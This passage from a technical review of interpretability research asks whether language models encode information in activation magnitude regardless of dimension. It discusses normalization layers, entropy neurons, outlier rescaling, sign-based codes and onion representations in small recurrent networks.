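A magnitude can reflect several things at once, and the total alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Bohn, Hacker and colleagues (2025) studied an example of this problem in *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity*, a preprint from the same laboratory. Neurons in this region fire less when an image is familiar, and a long-standing theory holds that the brain uses this drop to recognize familiar images. But memorable images make the same neurons fire more.

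Suppose a forgettable image produces an average rate of 10 when new and a memorable one produces 12. Bohn and colleagues measured an average drop of 7.6% for repeated images, which would lower these rates to 9.2 and 11.1 on the second viewing. If the brain treated any image with a rate above 10.5 as new, it would mistake the new forgettable image for a familiar one and the repeated memorable image for a new one, even though monkeys remember memorable images best.

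The team recorded from two monkeys and compared this visual region with the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. The correlation between firing rates for repeated images and memorability was 0.56 in the visual region and −0.01 in the hippocampus. Familiar images still produced less firing in the hippocampus, so its familiarity signal appears to be less affected by memorability.

Bohn and colleagues then asked what computation could turn the first signal into the second. Keeping only each neuron's strongest responses did not work. Removing the effect of memorability this way required discarding 93% of each neuron's response range, which also removed nearly all the information about familiarity.

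A weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates recovered familiarity better than their average did, and its results matched the monkeys' behavior. The average measures activity along the direction (1, 1, 1, …), which was 51 degrees away from the direction that best separated memorable from forgettable images. Because these directions differ, some neurons respond more to memorability and others more to familiarity. The recordings are consistent with the brain using a weighted sum but don't prove that it does.

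The successful reading depended on which neurons were active, which matters for magnitude coding because a norm in a language model could pose the same problem. If the norm rises with rare words, reasoning and depth, a later layer that received only the norm could not distinguish a rare word from a difficult step in an argument.

Magnitude signals of this kind also appear in recordings that cannot separate individual neurons. *Neural representations of visual memory in inferotemporal cortex* (2026) examined field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. In all four monkeys, the signal dropped less for repeated images when more trials had passed since the first viewing, as it did in individual neurons. A pooled measurement can reveal a real signal without showing how the brain decodes it.

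### Text statistics and their controls

Some properties of the text could produce both longer vectors and heavier tails. Each property needs its own control, because a classifier that detects only that property would appear to recognize a language or a style.

| Text property | How it could change the activation values | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | The last token has more or less text before it | Choose sentences with matching word counts within each language |
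| Token count | Averaging over more tokens dilutes extreme values | Match token counts, or record one vector at a fixed token position |
| Rare tokens | Rare tokens may have longer vectors and different outlier values | Match average token frequency, and record the vector at the same added token in every text |
| Script | Different characters produce different tokens | Write the Japanese sentences in the Latin alphabet |
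| Capitals | Capitalized words produce different and often rarer tokens | Convert the same sentences to upper case, and vary how finely they are split into tokens |

Sentence length and token count need separate controls because the number of tokens per character differs between languages. GPT-2's tokenizer builds tokens from bytes, and most Japanese characters take three bytes, so a short Japanese sentence can have more tokens than a longer English one. Upper-case words also tend to split into more tokens because they are less common in the text used to build the tokenizer.

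This suggests a single, untested explanation for Levinson's three most recognizable attributes. Japanese, Spanish and upper-case English all tend to break into more tokens than ordinary English. If the classifier detects this fragmentation, that would explain why upper case resembled a foreign language in his results. Converting text to lower case changes only names and the first letters of sentences, so it should have a weaker effect, as it did.

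A researcher could test whether the classifier relies on tokenization by splitting ordinary lower-case sentences into smaller tokens than the tokenizer would normally choose, while keeping the words and letters the same. If the classifier then labeled these sentences as upper case or Spanish, its success would depend more on tokens than on language.

Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, so averaging 30 such vectors instead of 10 would give a vector 42% shorter. Real activation vectors point partly in the same direction, so the effect would be smaller, but the difference in length could still separate classes with different token counts.

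Rare tokens are harder to control because they are part of what makes a text Japanese or technical. It helps to end every sentence with the same token, such as a line break, and record the activation vector only at that token. The token's embedding is identical for every class, so any difference between the vectors must come from the earlier text. Rare words in the sentence can still affect the vector, so matching their frequency is still worthwhile.

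Writing Japanese in the Latin alphabet keeps the language but changes the script. If a classifier trained on ordinary Japanese still recognized the romanized sentences, script alone could not explain its success. A failure would be less informative, since romanized Japanese is rare and the models may not process it as Japanese.

Two broader controls apply to all these properties. The first is a classifier that uses no activations, only token count, average token frequency, the share of capital letters and the share of characters outside the Latin alphabet. If it matched Levinson's scores, the activation values would have to improve on it to count as evidence of anything beyond these text statistics.

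The second control is an untrained copy of the language model, like the untrained image network that Jaegle and colleagues used. It receives the same tokens but has learned nothing about language. If its pooled values classified text as well as the trained model's, the signal would come from the input and the architecture. Higher scores for the trained model would show that training strengthened the signal, although the signal might still reflect rare tokens.

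Levinson's weaker results for subject matter may be more informative than his strong ones for Japanese, because sentences about economics and American football share a language, a script and a pattern of capitals, and probably have similar lengths. The main difference left to control is vocabulary. A researcher could hold out all sentences containing the most distinctive words of each subject, then check whether the scores, currently 0.2 to 0.35, stay above the 0.10 expected from guessing.

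## Testing whether the model uses magnitude regardless of dimension

Levinson's scores would not establish the use claim even if they held up under every control for fixed dimensions, norms and text statistics, because *Activation magnitudes matter on their own* describes a classifier but no experiment that changes the activations. The use claim is true only if later layers respond to large values whichever dimensions hold them. Most parts of a transformer can't easily do this. Normalization layers do it constantly, but in a very limited way.

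### Readable signals that a model ignores

A network's activations can contain clear traces of a quantity that the network then discards. For example, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduces an activation function for MLP layers that multiplies each value x by eˣ and then divides the results by the sum of the eˣ terms. The function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Without the division, the result would be about (218, 3, 218, 3).

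In most of their experiments, a LayerNorm came directly after this function. LayerNorm turns both of these vectors into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the division has no effect on the rest of the model. But the sum varies from text to text, and a classifier that read the values before the LayerNorm could use the sum to tell texts apart even if the model did not use it.

### What a linear layer can read

Before a layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales it. The two common versions are

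LayerNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ × (xᵢ − m) / √(average of (x − m)² + ε) + βᵢ

RMSNorm: yᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / √(average of x² + ε)

Here m is the mean of the vector's values and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The model learns the gain γᵢ and the offset βᵢ separately for each dimension. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm.

The layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix, and each row of the matrix produces one weighted sum. Setting normalization aside for now, a row's output is independent of which dimension holds each value only if all the row's weights are equal. If a vector has a 1 in dimension i and zeros elsewhere, the output is wᵢ. Moving the 1 to dimension j makes the output wⱼ, so the output stays the same for every such move only if every weight has the same value c. The output is then c times the sum of the vector's values, so it depends only on that sum.

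With LayerNorm, even the sum is gone, because subtracting the mean makes the values add up to 0. The learned gain complicates this slightly. If uᵢ is the value in dimension i after centering and division, the row computes

w₁γ₁u₁ + w₂γ₂u₂ + … + w_dγ_du_d + a constant

so the products wᵢγᵢ have to be equal, rather than the weights themselves. With gains of 1 and 2, weights of 1 and 1 give unequal products, and the output depends on which dimension holds which value. Weights of 2 and 1 give equal products, and the output is 2(u₁ + u₂), which is always 0. A linear layer after LayerNorm therefore can't extract any information that ignores dimensions.

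RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so a row with equal products can still measure one quantity, the ratio of the mean to the root mean square. A single large positive value would show up in this ratio, but the ratio would be 0 for both (1, −1, 20, −20) and (1, −1, 1, −1).

Attention doesn't easily avoid this problem, because its queries, keys and values are linear functions of the normalized vector. When a token attends to itself, the attention score multiplies query entries by key entries, which could in principle sum the squares of the vector's values, but normalization has already fixed that sum.

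An MLP layer can do more, because its neurons respond nonlinearly. But the detector described earlier, with one neuron per dimension, would ignore which dimension holds the extreme value only if each neuron's input weight cancelled the gain of its dimension, so that all the neurons responded at the same value of uᵢ. Such a detector would be visible in the weights as a large group of neurons, each with one dominant input weight, that together cover all the dimensions and have the same effect on the output.

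### The divisor in a normalization layer

The divisor in a normalization layer doesn't depend on which dimension holds each value, for the same reason that the norm doesn't. The table shows the results of applying RMSNorm to three vectors, with every gain set to 1 and ε ignored.

| Input | Divisor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 20) | 8.99 | (0.11, −0.11, 0.11, −0.11, 2.22) |
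| (20, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 8.99 | (2.22, −0.11, 0.11, −0.11, 0.11) |

A value of 20 shrinks the ordinary values from 1 to about 0.11, whichever dimension holds it. LayerNorm has a similar effect, with the gap between the 1s and the −1s falling from about 2.04 in the first normalized vector to about 0.25 in the second.

In a realistic model, it takes a much larger value to shrink the others this much. If one value in a 768-dimensional vector is 20 and the other 767 are 1 or −1, the others shrink only to 0.81 in magnitude. Shrinking them to 0.11 would take a value of about 248. Massive activations, which can exceed 1,000, are easily large enough.

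The divisor also carries very little information. With RMSNorm, it is the vector's norm divided by √d, and with LayerNorm, it is the same quantity after subtracting the mean. In the 768-dimensional vector, changing one value from 1 to 20 changes the divisor as much as making every value 23% larger. So the model does use magnitude regardless of dimension here, but only the vector's overall size, not the histogram that Levinson's classifier used.

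### Neurons that adjust confidence through the norm

Some neurons appear to work mainly by changing this divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, the scores a model gives each candidate for the next token.

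The unembedding matrix turns the last activation vector into logits. In GPT-2 Small, it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, and the team found about a dozen directions that contribute almost nothing to its output. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This makes the vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and shrinks the vector's other components.

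This makes the prediction less confident. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%. Doubling the divisor halves the logits to 2 and 0, which changes the probabilities to 88% and 12% but leaves the same token most likely.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. (The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.) They then repeated the measurement while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. They made both measurements on 25,600 tokens of web text, for six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones.

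Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference to the effect of the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons. The divisor accounted for about 80% of this effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small is especially active on repeated text. Researchers ran the model on 100-token passages, each repeated once. During the repetition, the model could predict most tokens confidently. When the researchers limited the neuron to its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident. On ordinary text, it slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

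This is good causal evidence that models use the norm, which in this case partly reflects repetition in the text. But the neuron detects the repetition in an ordinary way, through attention heads that continue repeated passages and raise its activation. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the activation fell nearly to its level in the first half.

Only the final division ignores which dimensions hold the values. The effect of the neuron's output also depends on its direction. If the neuron wrote the same values into other dimensions, the divisor would grow by a similar amount, but the values would also change the logits directly, which could make the wrong tokens more likely.

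### Outliers as rescaling devices

Outlier dimensions may do a similar job throughout the network. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model uses large values in a few fixed dimensions to control the size of all the other values after normalization. They call this outlier-driven rescaling.

The learned gains are part of their evidence. In one of their models, dimension 304 held large values for nearly all tokens. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304 was as low as 0.004. In the five-dimensional example, the 20 in the last dimension shrinks the other values during normalization, giving (0.11, −0.11, 0.11, −0.11, 2.22). A gain of 0.004 on the last dimension would then reduce the 2.22 to 0.009 without changing the other values.

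Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's norm (its absolute value divided by the norm), and suppose the outlier's gain is at most δ times the largest gain. Then

root mean square of the output ≤ largest gain × √(1 − r² + δ²r²)

For small δ, the limit falls toward 0 as the outlier takes up more of the norm. In the example, r is 0.995 and the limit is about 0.1.

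They also trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, varying how the models could produce or use outliers. Some had gated attention, which lets the model scale attention outputs directly, so it relies less on massive activations.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, residual stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 | – | Training failed |
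| Normalization layers replaced by a function applied to each value separately | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Replacing normalization nearly eliminated the outliers, which supports the idea that outliers and normalization work together. The model with the replacement also had a higher loss, but this is harder to interpret because the model trained successfully only at a much lower learning rate.

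Gated normalization provides more direct evidence. The model learns a multiplier for each normalized value, so it can rescale the values without outliers. The outliers became much smaller, and the loss did not rise. A simpler gate with a single multiplier for the whole vector reduced the outliers by a similar amount, though it improved performance less. One would expect this if the outliers mainly set one overall scale.

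Qiu and colleagues give a single loss for each setting, without a measure of variation between training runs, so gaps of a few thousandths could be noise. The failed training run and the changes in outlier size are much stronger evidence. Qiu and colleagues also say they did not investigate why models need this rescaling. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) adds a little support for the link with normalization, because a design that normalizes twice produced larger outliers than the standard one in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

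This account may also help explain why the OrthoAdam optimizer eliminated heavy tails only when the normalization layer had one gain for all dimensions. With a single gain, a model can't scale down an outlier separately after using it to shrink the other values, so outliers would be less useful for rescaling a vector.

Like entropy neurons, these outliers depend on specific dimensions. If the 20 moved to a dimension with a gain of 1, it would shrink the other values just as much, but the next layer would also receive a 2.22 where it normally receives a small value.

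### How well models work without normalization

If the divisor carried important information, models should do badly without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the divisor from GPT-2 Small with a little further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2.

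They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed number, the average over many tokens. This makes the layer linear, so longer vectors are no longer scaled down more than shorter ones. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they removed them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each removal. The table compares these models with ordinary GPT-2 models given the same amount of further training on text similar to GPT-2's original training data.

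| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.6% |

The drop in performance is small, but longer training did not remove it. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average prediction entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. On a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a typical loss close to normal but failed so badly on a few sequences that its mean loss was 130. Baroni and colleagues think it was extremely overconfident on those sequences.

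Replacing the activations of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. This confirms that these neurons depend on LayerNorm's divisor.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) obtained similar results with another method, which gradually turns normalization into fixed scaling during training. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, removing every normalization layer except the final one raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final one too was less reliable and required an extra training penalty to keep the vectors from growing, because once the correct token has the highest logit, a model without final normalization can reduce its loss just by making the vector longer.

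These experiments show that a language model can predict text well without the divisor, but not that the original models don't use it. Further training could shift its function to other parts of the model, and entropy neurons are a clear case where the original model uses the divisor. The experiments also remove normalization late in training, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that models trained without it from the start did much worse. Rescaling may therefore matter more for learning than for a finished model. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that they didn't test models with the large outliers common in modern language models.

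### Whether the norm can carry meaning

The known uses of the divisor mostly concern confidence and scale. Entropy neurons rarely change which token the model ranks as most likely, and Qiu and colleagues note that the outliers they studied appear regardless of the input. In the 2026 conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu described outliers as rescaling factors "rather than direct semantic contributors".

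The divisor in the final normalization can't favor, for example, Japanese words for one text and English words for another. It shrinks everything that depends on the text by the same factor, so in a model with RMSNorm it can't change how the model ranks possible next tokens. With LayerNorm, the offsets β stay the same size while the rest shrinks, so a large divisor pushes the prediction toward the same default for every text.

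Earlier layers can use magnitude in more ways. For example, a neuron might multiply the normalized value in dimension 1 by 3, subtract 1 and respond only if the result is positive. A normalized value of 1 gives 2, so the neuron responds. But if a 20 in another dimension causes normalization to shrink the value to 0.11, the result is −0.67 and the neuron doesn't respond. A large value in any dimension could therefore switch off a neuron that detects something meaningful.

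A model could turn the norm into an ordinary linear feature. If dimension 1 always held the same value before normalization, its value afterward would depend only on the divisor, so a linear layer could read the vector's size from it. A model could use long vectors to mark Japanese text and recover the mark this way. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested for anything like this, so it remains only a possibility. It would also be a code in the norm, so it would not satisfy the irreducibility claim.

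### Three ways to change the vector

Finding out whether a model uses a fuller magnitude code means changing the activation vector while the model runs. Three changes are especially relevant.

| Change | What would support a magnitude code | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the tail values with ordinary values in other dimensions, keeping the norm fixed | The model still treats the text as Japanese | It does so no more often than after an equally large random change |
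| Move a single extreme value to another dimension | Its effect on the output stays the same | Its effect disappears or depends on the new dimension |
| Multiply the whole vector by a number, keeping the direction fixed | Nothing decisive, since other codes allow the same results | Nothing decisive |

Researchers have run versions of the rescaling test. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that rescaling the model's last activation vector can't reduce the loss if the final normalization layer is in place, because that layer divides out the change in scale.

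Rescaling at an earlier layer does have an effect. The next layer receives the same normalized values as before and produces the same output, but it adds that output to a longer residual stream, so the output has less influence on the stream's direction. If the stream holds (4, 0) and the layer adds (0, 3), the result is (4, 3). Doubling the stream first gives (8, 3), which points in a noticeably different direction.

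This makes the earlier rescaling results hard to interpret. Lengthening steered vectors improved fluency and shrinking high-norm vectors harmed reasoning, but both changes also altered the size of what was already in the stream relative to what later layers added. A useful control would multiply the later layers' outputs by the same number, which would cancel the change exactly, apart from the effect of ε.

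In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr (2024) rescaled activation vectors to strengthen, weaken or reverse directions a model already used. On synthetic tasks, this steered the model about as well as adding new vectors. We would expect the same result if the model represented features linearly.

None of the studies discussed here ran the other two tests. Swapping values is more informative than rescaling them because it changes neither the scores from Levinson's classifier nor the divisor in the next normalization layer.

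Shuffling all the values would be too destructive. In 768 dimensions, a shuffled vector whose values average 0 is almost perpendicular to the original, so the model would lose nearly all its linear features at once. It would probably produce nonsense whether or not it also used a magnitude code. Swapping only the tail values does less damage, but it can still change the vector's direction substantially. In a vector with one value of 20 and 767 values of 1 or −1, exchanging the 20 with a 1 turns the vector by about 46 degrees. The swap should therefore be compared with turning the original vector by the same angle in a random direction, keeping its norm unchanged.

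If an extreme value moves from a dimension with a learned gain of 0.004 to one with a gain of 1, the next layer receives a value 250 times as large. This could change the output even if the layer treated all dimensions alike. Choosing dimensions with similar gains would avoid this problem.

LLaMA2-7B would be a good model for testing the effect of moving a single massive activation to another dimension, because its accuracy depends heavily on these activations. If accuracy stayed about the same after the move, the model would need only the norm. A sharp drop would mean that the model needs the value in its usual dimension, as one would expect if attention uses that dimension to identify the first token.

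A further test could use the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, which Baroni and colleagues have released in the same three sizes that Levinson studied. In these models, the divisor is the same for every token. If his classifier worked just as well on them, the signal it uses would not depend on the divisor. The models could use this signal only through their attention or MLP layers, where dimensions normally matter.

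## Comparing magnitude coding with known ways models store information

A code that ignores which dimension holds each value loses almost all of a vector's capacity, so even if magnitude coding is real, it could hold only a short summary of the text. Magnitude also carries information in several better-documented schemes, but all of them except the vector's overall length rely on known directions or dimensions.

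### How much each kind of code can hold

Suppose each of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions can take four distinguishable levels. If the dimensions count, there are 4^768 possible vectors. The capacity in bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

768 × log₂ 4 = 1,536 bits

If the dimensions don't count, the only thing that matters is how many values sit at each level. That leaves four counts that add up to 768, which mathematicians call a multiset. To find out how many multisets there are, picture 768 dots in a row with three dividers that split them into four groups. That makes 771 symbols, and choosing which three are dividers fixes all four counts:

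771 × 770 × 769 / 6 = 76,088,705

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 26.2, so the code that ignores dimensions has less than 2% of the capacity of the other one.

Identifying one of Levinson's 120 pairs of subject and attribute takes only 6.9 bits, so such a label fits easily in the code, with room left for a tone or a confidence level. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits. The code could hold one token but not two, let alone the contents of a paragraph.

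The gap depends on how finely the model can distinguish values.

| Levels per dimension | Bits if dimensions count | Bits if dimensions are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,536 | 26 |
| 16 | 3,072 | 104 |
| 256 | 6,144 | 824 |

These figures are upper limits, and a real model would probably fall well short of them. To use all 26 bits, the model would have to set the four counts exactly, but the same 768 values also have to hold its ordinary features. If those features made each dimension equally likely to be at any of the four levels, independently of the other dimensions, the count at any one level would average 192 with a standard deviation of 12. A magnitude code would have to move dozens of values to a different level to stand out reliably from that variation.

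A label for language or style is small enough to fit in a magnitude code, so limited capacity doesn't rule out Levinson's result. But it makes a magnitude code very unlikely to be able to replace the ordinary one.

### Strength along a direction

In a linear representation, magnitude is a feature's strength along its own direction, so it is not magnitude regardless of dimension.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that models store some concepts as directions, and the strong version that they store all of them this way. Magnitude coding conflicts only with the strong version, because a model could have a magnitude code for language alongside thousands of ordinary directions.

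That makes it important to know what ordinary directions do to the pooled histogram when many of them are active at once. Suppose each feature's direction has 12 nonzero entries of equal size and random sign, in 12 dimensions picked at random from 768. If a text activates K of these features, each with strength 5, the values in its vector have approximately

standard deviation = 5 × √(K/768)

kurtosis = 3 + 61/K

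The 61 is the excess kurtosis of a single direction (768/12 − 3). Its effect shrinks as K grows and the sum gets closer to a bell curve.

| Active features | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 4.0 |

A classifier given the activation values without their dimensions could use either difference to separate texts with 30 active features from texts with 60, although a single vector gives only a rough estimate of kurtosis. Dividing each vector by its norm would remove the difference in width but not in kurtosis.

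A purely linear code could therefore pass both the control for vector length and the split-half test if some kinds of text activate more features than others. Moving the large values to other dimensions would still distinguish it from magnitude coding.

### Sign patterns

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, with its claim that signs carry content and sizes only confidence, is almost the opposite of magnitude coding.

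In the sign-only prediction test, Nalagatla used 200 prompts per model and also tried keeping only the 800 largest values and shuffling the signs. The table shows how often the right token was among the top five.

| Model | Signs of all dimensions | Signs of the 800 largest values only | Signs shuffled across dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 84.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72.0% | 81.5% | 0% |
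| Mistral 7B | 93.0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.5% | 77.0% | 0% |

The intact vectors ranked the right token first at least 99.5% of the time. No language model predicts ordinary text that well, so "right" seems to mean the token the full model would have predicted.

The drop to 0% after shuffling shows that the unembedding matrix needs each sign in its own dimension.

Keeping only the 800 largest values improves results, so magnitude also indicates which dimensions are worth reading. The same selection rule applies to every dimension, but the content still depends on which dimensions it selects.

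These results don't require the model to use signs as its code, because a model that stored everything as ordinary directions could produce the same pattern. Replacing a vector's values with their signs preserves much of its direction. If the values follow a distribution that falls off like e^(−|x|) on both sides, the cosine similarity between the vector and its signs is about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Keeping only the signs of the 800 values largest in magnitude, and setting the rest to zero, raises the similarity to 0.86 in a 2,560-dimensional model like Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.80 in the 5,120-dimensional Qwen3-32B. Shuffling the signs brings it close to 0.

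#### Flipping the signs of a concept

Nalagatla also changed signs while the models ran. For a concept such as animals, Nalagatla first found the dimensions whose signs best separate animal words from the rest of the vocabulary, then reversed those signs at a late layer without changing the sizes and measured the change in the logits of animal words. The table averages the published results for five concepts.

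| Model | Concept's signs reversed | Concept's signs forced to their usual values | Same number of random signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Reversing the concept's own signs clearly had the largest effect. The random flips lowered some logits in Gemma by more than 4, although Nalagatla describes them as having roughly no effect. Two of the 20 cases also did not show the expected drop. Logits for animal words in Mistral fell by only 1.9, and those for country words in Qwen3-32B rose slightly.

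Forcing the signs to their usual values is a weak control because most of them already had those values. A better control flipped the signs of a different concept's dimensions, excluding any the two concepts shared. This had about as little effect as random flips, so the drop depends on which dimensions change.

The drop counts against a magnitude code for these concepts, since the edit didn't change any absolute values. But a linear code also predicts the drop, because a logit is a weighted sum, and flipping the sign of a value that raised it subtracts twice that value's contribution.

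The edit also had to be made near the output. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, it had no effect at layer 48 but worked at layer 60. Nalagatla attributes the failure at layer 48 to later layers rebuilding the damaged pattern from earlier context.

#### What changed in the later paper

Reversing signs could suppress a concept, but setting them to their usual values could not induce one. Nalagatla first took this to mean that inducing a concept requires larger magnitudes. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) drops this explanation and argues instead that the dimensions that help the model write about a concept are almost entirely different from the ones that reveal it.

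To test this, they took the signs of a concept's output weights and added a pattern with the same signs to the input of the attention layers' output matrix. The models then wrote fluently about the chosen concept in 60% to 77% of trials, as judged by another language model. The revised account therefore gives magnitude a smaller role and the dimensions an even larger one.

Nalagatla and colleagues also tested more directly whether sizes matter. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, which made the model lose the right answer, then restored the original signs at one early layer but kept the corrupted sizes. In eight models, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the answer's lost probability, while random signs made things worse.

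Restoring the signs was enough, which suggests that the answer didn't depend on the exact sizes. But the corruption may have left the overall histogram mostly unchanged, in which case a code in the histogram would have survived too. The experiment also tested factual answers, whereas Levinson's classifier did best on languages and upper case.

Sign and size are not fully separate, because a value's sign depends on where zero is. In some of their tests, Nalagatla and colleagues subtract each dimension's mean before taking signs. If an outlier dimension has a mean of 12, a value of 14 becomes positive and a value of 10 becomes negative, so a difference in size becomes a difference in sign. The choice of mean also matters a lot. In Gemma 3-4B, means from isolated tokens and means from running text gave opposite signs in 48.5% of dimensions.

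Activation sizes also contain information beyond confidence in the small artificial networks the team built to study superposition. Vectors reduced to their signs kept only 44% to 70% of the explained variance, although in most cases the signs were still enough to identify which features were active.

The language models ranged from 1.4 to 32 billion parameters, and the team measured suppression only in logits, not in generated text. Neither version of the work mentions peer review. The signs' predictive accuracy seems well supported for these models, but the claim that the models store content in signs needs evidence that would not also appear if they used an ordinary linear code.

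### Onion representations

The clearest case of a network storing information in scale comes from small recurrent models. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and store information about it in a single vector, the hidden state. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order.

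The smallest networks stored each token at its own scale. The first token was largest and each later one was smaller, like the layers of an onion. The hidden state is roughly

h = s₁E(token 1) + s₂E(token 2) + s₃E(token 3) + …

where E gives each symbol's vector and s is the scale for each place in the sequence.

For example, let symbol A have vector (1, 0), let B have (0, 1), and let the scales be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

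(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The A component is largest, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The B component is now largest, so the network outputs B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final A.

Direction therefore still identifies the token, while scale gives its place in the sequence. Swapping the two values in the hidden state would make the network decode the sequence as B, A, B instead. So onion representations are not magnitude coding in Levinson's sense, even though magnitude carries information that no single direction captures.

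#### Testing the onion account

Csordás and colleagues tested this by editing the hidden state to replace one or more tokens, then checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The linear edits assumed that each place in the sequence had its own set of directions, either for single tokens or for pairs of neighbors. The scale-based edit subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by the scale for that place:

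h′ = h + s × [E(new token) − E(old token)]

Each dimension could have its own scale, so the dimensions mattered here too.

| Hidden size | Task accuracy | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, pairs | Scale-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
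| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Although the two smallest networks did the task well, the linear edits almost never worked on them, but the scale-based edit usually did. When the team fixed the scaling parameters instead of learning them, the scale-based edit's accuracy at size 64 dropped from 87% to 21%, so the particular scales mattered.

A plausible reason for this solution is that the state has only 48 or 64 dimensions. With 30 symbols and nine places, giving every combination its own direction would take 270 directions, while an onion representation needs 30.

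An edit based on magnitude can evidently succeed in a network that has a linear code, so its success alone doesn't show that the network uses magnitude coding. In the largest networks, of size 1,024, the scale-based edit scored 0.94 even though the linear edit was perfect. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate the way large networks store tokens in separate dimensions.

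Reading an onion representation also takes several steps, because the network has to output the largest token and remove it before it can read the next. Ordinary classifiers, including one with nonlinear layers, failed to read the whole sequence at once from the small networks' hidden state. A purpose-built classifier that removed one token at a time reached 98%. Standard probes could therefore miss a code of this kind in a language model.

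Csordás and colleagues think transformers could also learn onion representations, because a transformer has to fit a huge number of features into a limited residual stream. They did not test this, and it appears nobody has since. Normalization would not prevent it, because dividing the whole vector by one number keeps the ratios between the scales. But attention gives a transformer access to earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

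### SuperActivators

Extreme values also matter in recent work on concept detection, but there the extremes occur across tokens rather than dimensions. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, start with a concept vector, a direction associated with something like "joy" or "animal". They score each token by the dot product of its activation vector z with the concept vector v:

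score = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_dv_d

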